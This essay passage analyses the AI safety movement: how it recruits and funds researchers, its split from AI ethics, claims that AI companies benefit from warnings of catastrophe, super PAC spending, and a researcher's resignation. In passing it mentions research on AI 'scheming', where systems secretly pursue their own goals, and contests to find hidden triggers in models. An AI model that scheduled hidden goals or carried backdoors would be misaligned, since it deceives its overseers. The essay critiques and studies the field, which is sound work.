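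The numbers are also easy to repeat outside the movement. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked each guest at one of his Senate forums on AI for a P(doom). Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it, so these forecasts lack the usual check. But putting numbers on beliefs also makes disagreement clear. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and forecasters with good track records argue for months about the risks to humanity. By the end, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. Neither group had changed the other's views much.

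Research papers can determine what newcomers think is worth working on. Many trainees have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal parts to work out how it reaches its answers. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complained that the newcomers ignore mainstream venues and rediscover existing methods. Some academics took up the subject anyway. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024, "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work.

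Prize competitions draw new people into the movement. The forum user oliver z, recruiting staff for the Center for AI Safety, listed competitions among the projects meant to "accelerate the growth of the safety community". Some contests set technical problems, such as finding hidden triggers in a model. Others focused on arguments for concern, including a 2022 competition that offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that might convince policymakers, executives and researchers that AI safety matters. A contest like this rewards the most persuasive arguments, which may not be the soundest.

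By contrast, Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest asked for considerations that could change the funder's own views about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reports 135 entries and first prizes of $50,000. The funder gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the 2022 tournament, which it considered a challenge to the worldview behind its own grants. A community that wanted only agreement wouldn't have paid for such challenges, although the funder still chose the winners.

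### Recruiting at Stanford

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported on student recruitment in an article that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, helped the epidemiologist Steve Luby develop a freshman class on preventing human extinction. Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, but some were more worried that AI would become as smart as people and destroy mankind. Open Philanthropy gave the two men more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which sponsors a student group.

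In the summer of 2022, Gabriel Mukobi announced a club called Stanford AI Alignment. He illustrated the plan with a drawing of a tree, in which the soil was a broad group of students, the roots were the most promising ones, and the trunk was the pipeline that would carry them upwards. To protect the club's reputation, he wrote, it would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". This meant the club would not seek out the people on campus best able to say what was wrong with the argument about AI risk.

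Mukobi's email to student lists that September offered free bubble tea and a seminar for course credit. It mentioned human extinction but not effective altruism or longtermism. Ahmed complained to Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to leave out the connection with EA. A student choosing a career should know who is making the argument, though perhaps those who left out the connection only wanted it to get a fair hearing.

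About 100 students had completed the Stanford discussions by mid-2023. Similar groups had started on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within eighteen months, and many of their leaders held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. The fellowship paid undergraduates up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said these risks weren't getting enough attention, partly because people thought them speculative, and compared the work to preparing for pandemics before Covid. His argument may justify the spending, but being paid this much also gives students a strong reason not to change their minds about the risks.

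Some insiders joke about how the movement recruits. *Now what*, a LessWrong post about building the field, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which a newcomer reasons that recruiting two others doubles his impact. The post points out that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research.

### How far apart are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller measured the split between AI safety and AI ethics by taking papers from twelve conferences and linking authors who had written together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations overall were within one field, with figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Those two figures imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one between the fields. That makes 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1%, but only if collaborations with "mixed" authors, the half or so whose papers fit both fields, don't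 count. The overall figure therefore seems to cover only authors who belong to one field or the other.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that dependence comes from a few very prolific authors and would appear however the authors were grouped. Their evidence on distance is better, since 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. This is a real gap, but "schism", their word for it, is too strong.

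### Has isolation cost the field rigour?

Transformer criticises AI safety's distance from academic research in general. Safety researchers who expect superintelligence within a few years don't want to wait months for a conference to review a paper, so they built a faster system with its own training, funding and places to publish. As a result, the article argues, a small, like-minded group does much of the world's preparation for advanced AI, and its ideas don't get enough scrutiny. Transformer is itself fairly close to the movement, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

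The article's best example is research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. One group of critics compared it with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers were so eager to find language that they read too much into what the animals did. The critics wrote that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI soon. These critics want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

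David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues: they were busy, they didn't know how to write such papers, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The first two are forgivable, but the third is a poor reason for people who want governments to act on their conclusions.

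Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure the problem with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone and estimates that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 27.8%. A paper that announces a new result can hardly cite a replication of it, and the pilot included no ordinary machine-learning papers for comparison. The study supports the case for more checking, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers check less than other machine-learning researchers.

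### The replies

Defenders can say that universities rejected the field first. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that AI safety still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger ones. People who couldn't get a hearing had to talk to one another. This explains how the isolation began better than why it has lasted, because part of the community still prefers its own forums even though Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia.

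Most new fields can't pay undergraduates $80,000, but they all recruit students, train them and cite their own work, and the critics have done some of this too. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue that included Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that it brought together work that had struggled to get published, including a paper of her own that a conference had rejected. The contributors then reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often found such work too negative or too sweeping, and that the editors wanted to push back. A LessWrong author could make much the same complaint about machine-learning reviewers.

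People in the field also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common the dissent is, but they are evidence against the idea that recruits all absorb one doctrine.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project is AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat those subjects as marginal. The field's boundary matters because it affects who gets to speak to politicians as an expert. On their definition, Roytburg and Miller were measuring a gap between two parts of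 the same field.

This supports the critics in one way, since a movement benefits if it gets "safety" to mean mainly its own concern. But it also makes the size of the field a bad measure of the size of the movement. *What holds AI safety together?* maps 200 papers with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and some of those authors may have no opinion about extinction.

### Persuasion or selection?

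The movement may have grown by persuading people who weren't worried before, or by finding people already inclined to worry and giving them friends and jobs, while others left. Either process would produce a group whose members agree, so their agreement alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Researchers could tell whether a group persuades its members or just loses its doubters by following everyone who comes to the first meeting, including those who leave. Suppose ten students join a reading group, five with a P(doom) of 1% and five with 20%, for an average of 10.5%. If the five doubters drop out, the average rises to 20% even though nobody has changed their mind. If the group persuades people, individual students' estimates rise, including those of students who later quit.

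Even then, the students might have become worried anyway, because of ChatGPT or the news. A better test would survey whole campuses and compare them. A club can grow just by attracting students who are already worried, but if it persuades students, the share who are worried should rise faster at its university than at similar universities without a club. ChatGPT reached all of them at about the same time, so its effect would mostly cancel out. The spread of clubs to some 20 campuses in 2022 and 2023 was a good opportunity for such a survey. A study like Ahmed's, which covers people and institutions already involved, can't replace it.

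The individual stories suggest some of both. Mukobi found the idea of extinction hard to believe when he first heard it. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, having been concerned about animal welfare, and by 2022 rapid progress in AI had made the warnings look prescient to him. So he changed his mind, but in a group he had chosen to join, and partly because AI had advanced. Luby and Edwards taught the same class and shared grants, yet Luby seems to have found the arguments persuasive and Edwards didn't. Edwards was convinced that there should be room to think about AI safety only after ChatGPT and the models that followed, and he still considered climate change the bigger threat.

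Since 2023, selection has probably become more important. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with alignment mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it now rejects nearly as large a share of applicants as Harvard does. The movement only had to give someone like Joseph Kostousov something to do, since he didn't need persuading. He had learned about the problem in his last year of high school, and he started a student group in Toronto in 2025. In the University of Toronto's *Studying AI safety through student collaboration*, he said that experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%.

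Before ChatGPT, few people outside the movement discussed AI risk, so the movement's own arguments must have played a larger part in recruiting people. Those they persuaded had mostly come to LessWrong or effective altruism for other reasons. The movement never recruited the general public this way. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the community for sounding the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal.

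## Do AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe?

When Sam Altman says that AI could kill everyone, newspapers around the world report it. In May 2023, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and much of the coverage focused on their signatures. According to the interest explanation, executives give these warnings because doing so is good for business.

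Critics describe several ways AI companies might gain from fear of catastrophe. It might attract investors by making the product sound powerful, lead governments to pass rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow, or draw attention away from harm the companies are already doing. These claims support one another less than critics tend to assume. An executive who only wants to impress investors would prefer fear that leads to no rules, but one who wants protection from competitors needs enough fear to get a law passed.

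### Fear as advertising

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse are helping to sell the same product. Both groups, they say, tell the public that thinking machines are inevitable. A customer who hears an executive worry that his software may outwit humanity will assume that it can handle her invoices. Bender and Hanna also hold that the software doesn't think and only produces plausible text. That claim is harder to defend now than it was in 2023, but talk of catastrophe could help sell the software whether or not they are right about what it can do.

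The best example is OpenAI's announcement in February 2019 that it would hold back the full version of its GPT-2 model because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Reporters wrote about an AI that was too dangerous to release, and five months later Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI. OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then its executives knew, if they hadn't before, that danger makes good publicity. But OpenAI had warned of spam and fake news, not catastrophe, and Microsoft had ordinary reasons to invest, since it gained a large customer for its cloud business and a route to new products.

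Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raised the same suspicion after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown within one week in September 2026. She asked whether this was hype meant to attract more investment, and argued that the same people would probably profit from both the AI boom and spending on AI safety. She acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the warnings. This doesn't refute her, since prices fall for many reasons, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were hype.

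Coincidences in the other direction are just as easy to find. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, first touched a market value of $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out, but its shares had already jumped by about 24% five days earlier, when the company forecast much higher sales. A proper test would take the dates of many prominent warnings and measure how AI shares moved against the rest of the market just after each one, leaving out days with earnings reports or product launches. The critics who make the hype claim haven't offered anything like this.

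Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for a link between talk of extinction and investment and found no evidence of one. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while such talk increased. They think ChatGPT explains both, since it excited investors and alarmed many other people. That is much more likely than talk of extinction driving the investment, although evidence is lacking partly because hardly anyone has looked for it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral on the question.

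Executives' own writing gives the hype claim mixed support. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) checked 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, sentence by sentence, for excessive faith in technology. The executives differed considerably, but their dominant story combined promises of utopia with claims that progress was inevitable. Many admitted risks only as a lead-in to proposing more technology, which fits Bender and Hanna's account because even a warning becomes a reason to build. But faith in technology generally increased after ChatGPT came out, so the executives relied more on hope when they had the most to sell, which Bender and Hanna might not expect. Pérez-Urbina deliberately makes no claims about how audiences reacted, so the study can't show whether fear ever persuaded an investor.

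The idea that AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe is also somewhat odd, because an investor who took a 10% chance of human extinction literally would have little reason to want the shares. Such talk works as advertising only on people who hear that AI is powerful and ignore the claim that it could be deadly, though many may do so. Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

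If alarm were good for business, we would also expect companies to let their staff raise it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Perhaps companies welcome alarm when their chief executives control it, but not when it comes from engineers who can describe a particular failure. In that case, only vague warnings would be profitable, which is a narrower claim than the one Bender and Hanna make.

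### Rules that only big companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Suppose a licence to train advanced AI costs $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and security. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the licence. A start-up with revenue of $5 million couldn't afford it, and the larger company might be willing to pay $20 million a year to keep the start-up out of the market.

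In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later included licensing in their plan for an AI law, and Politico reported the argument that followed. Deborah Raji predicted that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, and that it would entrench "existing monopolies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, summed up the message to Congress as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." He saw an agenda to control who could develop the technology.

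Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that the opposite was true. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, because their systems are less dangerous and wouldn't be covered by the rules.

Levine is right about some start-ups. If the rules apply only to models above a certain size, they won't affect a company building a small program to read X-rays. But Raji is right about a start-up that wants to overtake OpenAI, because it would eventually have to train a model above that size. Such start-ups matter most if the worry is monopoly. It is less clear how much a licence would add to their burden, because training a model that large already takes hundreds of millions of dollars for computing.

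Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, applied the argument to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large tech companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Meta fits this theory rather well, since it was giving its models away at the time and was also among the most dismissive of the danger. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, complained about speculative and futuristic predictions. But business interests then explain Meta's calm as well as they explain OpenAI's alarm, so neither company's opinion is much use as evidence about the danger.

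The people who were alarmed about AI didn't agree about licences either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Jason Matheny, who became an Anthropic trustee that September, recommended licensing to a House committee. Their public disagreement is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic was campaigning for licences.

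### What the companies asked for

A better guide to what companies want from governments is what they do when a law is about to pass.

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on "high risk" systems. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to keep general-purpose models like its own out of that category. In May 2023, eight days after urging the Senate to require licences for AI, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he took this back within days. That autumn two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, urged their governments to spare general-purpose models from binding rules. The start-ups' alarm supports Raji's argument, because they acted as if they had the most to lose. But OpenAI's lobbying and Altman's remark suggest that the company didn't expect the rules to protect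 it.

California's SB 1047 is a clearer test of capture theory, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and justified this by the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the leading companies should have welcomed it if the capture claim were right. OpenAI wrote that rules of this kind should come from the federal government, and two of its former researchers said publicly that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. Anthropic got the bill weakened and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that it could burden the state's AI companies and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

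The dispute then moved to elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described Leading the Future's super PACs as trying to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them. A rival network, Public First, favours stricter regulation. The sums below come from two profiles in the writer Molly White's election tracker, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*.

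| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light regulation, with one national framework that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million together; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic and some of its staff |
| Spending on races in the 2026 cycle | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, up to 22 October |
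| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |

These figures exclude any spending by the two networks' nonprofits on other kinds of campaigning. Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). But by June, "pro-safety" groups, which want regulation, had spent nearly $28 million, more than the $22 million spent by "pro-innovation" groups, Fortune (2026) reported. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million, most of it before November, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

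Bores, a New York assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores did not stop a supporter of regulation from winning the nomination.

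The network did no better in the general election. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. By then the network was putting most of its money into safe seats. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

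This spending is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies spread fear to get protective rules. Brockman helped pay for a campaign against a politician for writing a safety law. He used his own money, not OpenAI's, but he is the company's president. A subtler capture theory is still possible. A weak national law that cancels stricter state laws would suit most AI companies very well, and Leading the Future is openly asking for one. But nobody needs to talk about extinction to get that law, and Andreessen, one of the network's biggest donors, thinks the danger is very small.

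Anthropic is a harder case because it behaves as a company would if the capture claim were true of it. Its executives warn about catastrophe, and it pays people to campaign for regulation. Rules that require safety testing would cost it less than they would cost a rival that does little testing now. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would help its business. In February it announced a $20 million gift to Public First's parent nonprofit. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was the group's only disclosed donor. Amodei and five colleagues have also given the super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its gift to the nonprofit couldn't go towards elections. The restriction may have little effect, since the gift could free other money for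 elections.

Sincere worry would produce the same behaviour, though. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), Anthropic said that the nonprofit "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", a position one would expect from people who think the technology is dangerous. To separate the two motives, one would need to see Anthropic support a rule that hurts it more than its competitors. Even the slowdown that Amodei called for in September doesn't settle the matter, because it could keep today's leading companies ahead.

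Warnings have also lost the industry some goodwill, because voters seem to have taken them as a reason to dislike the companies that gave them. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres and AI systems that will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

### Do warnings about the future hide harm in the present?

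On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The first work it cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper over which Gebru had lost her job at Google. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings words together according to probability without understanding them. Four of the paper's authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticized the letter within days.

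They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated text and images. But they thought that hype and fearmongering overshadowed these proposals, and that imaginary "powerful digital minds" were the wrong thing to worry about. They said AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data without permission, filling the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws to make companies disclose what they train their models on and take responsibility for the results.

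The letter is poor evidence that companies use fear as a distraction. It called on them to stop work, and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis didn't sign it. Musk signed it in the same month he registered a new AI company, which would have had six months to catch up if his rivals had paused.

That June the editors of Nature also urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. They argued that talk of doom encourages a race between nations and lets a narrow group of technologists dominate the discussion. Lennard applied the charge to 2026, when executives issued warnings just as opposition to data centres was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She found the timing suspicious and called talk of existential risk "highly convenient" whatever the executives really believed.

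This claim is easier to test than the other two because it predicts that people who hear about extinction will care less about everything else AI does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody could take part twice.

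Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants in the February experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the May experiment rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be, and those in the June experiment rated capability, likelihood and significance.

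Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. It also raised their ratings of AI's capacity for present harm, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

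One result, however, suggested that reading about extinction does distract people from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In June the same comparison showed a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The May result was therefore probably noise, but these data can't rule out a real effect.

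In June, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as about equal, though someone picturing the end of humanity would presumably think it worse than biased software. Perhaps many participants used the scales to express their general level of concern, in which case small changes in the ratings don't mean much.

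The experiments are still the best available evidence, and they count against the idea that fear of extinction crowds out people's other worries. But they tested the effect of reading five headlines once, not of three years of news coverage. The critics were also mostly worried about the attention of lawmakers and institutions, rather than the public's. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress has so little patience for technology that "we get one shot" before it moves on. No survey of the public can test that, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring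 at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### Money and legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues examine the institutional side of the distraction argument, which they reconstruct in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from harm that AI is causing today. They then ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

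They accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but note that tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, and played the dangers down. On the framing of public debate, they point out that present harms hurt a company's brand. When Google's Gemini model produced historically absurd images of people in early 2024, Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline rather than changing the subject to superintelligence.

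The evidence about politicians is more useful, and it suggests that they have addressed AI's present harms as well as catastrophic risks. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Chuck Schumer held nine forums on AI in the Senate in the autumn of 2023, and only one of them, in December, was mainly about alignment and "doomsday scenarios". The others dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. In 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing sexual images without consent, including deepfakes.

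The Bletchley Park summit is the critics' best example. The British government concentrated on extreme risks there and left most of the harms described in *Stochastic Parrots* to other meetings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that it makes sense for an international summit to discuss global dangers, just as climate summits don't spend much time on local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but a prime minister has limited time for AI, and Rishi Sunak spent two days that year mainly on the subject the critics wanted him to spend less time on.

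On funding, they rely on a check that Erich Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp, but he admitted that most people on both sides had made claims without checking them. He found that funders had not abandoned the organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the pause letter, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. Google searches for AI ethics organisations and their best-known advocates mostly held steady or rose. Grunewald's estimates suggested that interest in existential risk somewhat reduced searches about copyright, but they depended on a very simple model of why people search for things.

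His data stop less than a year after the alarm began, and foundations often take longer than that to change what they fund. Donors now spend far more on AI risk than the Ford Foundation ever gave to AI ethics, but that gap doesn't show that AI risk has drawn money away from AI ethics. If Dustin Moskovitz had never heard of AI risk, he would more likely have spent his fortune on malaria nets than on the Algorithmic Justice League.

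Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased text out of a model's training data may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control, so a regulator with one team of engineers has to choose between the two. Researchers could measure how often such trade-offs occur by counting hearing time, staff and enforcement cases in several countries before and after 2023, but so far both sides have mostly argued from examples.

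### Benefit and cause

Even if the critics were right that AI companies gain a great deal from talk of catastrophe, that would not show that the gain explains the talk. Fire insurers do better when people are afraid of fire, and they have paid for a lot of research and publicity about it, but people were afraid of fire long before anybody sold insurance.

Anyone who claims that the benefits to AI companies caused their warnings of catastrophe has to show how. An executive might give warnings he doesn't believe because they are profitable. He might also come to believe them sincerely for the same reason. Or investors might prefer founders who sound alarmed, so that alarmed people end up running the biggest companies without any of them having changed their minds.

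If executives were lying about the danger, their private statements should differ from their public ones. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email to Musk that later came out in court, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email matches the concern he had expressed publicly. But he was also pitching a company in it, so it can be hard to separate belief from ambition even in private messages.

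If executives were persuading themselves that AI was dangerous, their alarm should have grown with their revenue. Altman's position moved the other way for a while. Two years after he asked the Senate for licences, when OpenAI was worth many times more, he told another Senate hearing that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". If money influenced him, it seems to have reduced his alarm.

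There is some evidence that alarm attracted investors to Anthropic. Its early investors Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried backed founders who shared their fears about AI, and without their money Amodei might have remained a worried researcher who got little press attention. But both investors were worried before they invested, so someone else must have alarmed them first.

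## Why do critics on the left and the right blame the same movement for opposite reasons?

Critics on the right also say that AI companies profit from fear. Marc Andreessen made the fullest case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published in June 2023, a week after the statement on extinction risk. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong. The bootleggers wanted legal sellers out of business, and the Baptists gave them a respectable argument for the bans.

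In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel that the government protected from start-ups and open-source models. He thought people who earn salaries or grants by worrying about AI were probably bootleggers too. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he believed the big banks had after 2008, when rules meant to restrain them left them bigger.

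This argument is stronger than the claim that executives are faking, because most people who fear AI can be sincere and still serve someone else's interests. But it applies equally well to opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that would gain from light rules, and many people sincerely believe that faster AI progress will cure diseases. Andreessen needed a separate argument to dismiss the danger itself, which was that a computer program is only mathematics and has no wish to kill anybody. That doesn't answer the usual worry, which is that a system could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, without any ill will.

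In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed a California law that exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its requirements. As with licensing, the exemption doesn't help a start-up that wants to catch up.

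OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, joined the criticism that same week. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that Sacks and Kwon had each alleged that some safety advocates were secretly serving their own interests or those of billionaires. The advocates called this intimidation. Kwon's criticism is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole industry benefits from alarm, because OpenAI was attacking the people who raise it.

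### Did someone stage Jacob Coxon's resignation?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and he said neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), recounts that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building.

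When a company's chief executive agrees with an employee who has just denounced it, people will suspect a publicity stunt. Coxon expected this and denied it in his posts. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios interview published the next day, that he had left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he wasn't doing Anthropic's marketing. He still had shares in OpenAI, but it is hard to see how calling OpenAI irresponsible would raise their value.

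He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would cut corners later, under pressure to race. He was making a prediction and had no hidden wrongdoing to report, though the press called him a whistleblower.

Conservative outlets suspected the safety movement of staging Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), a post on X by the technology outlet Pirate Wires, said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety figures, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. Smith (2026) took up the story for the conservative site RedState in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

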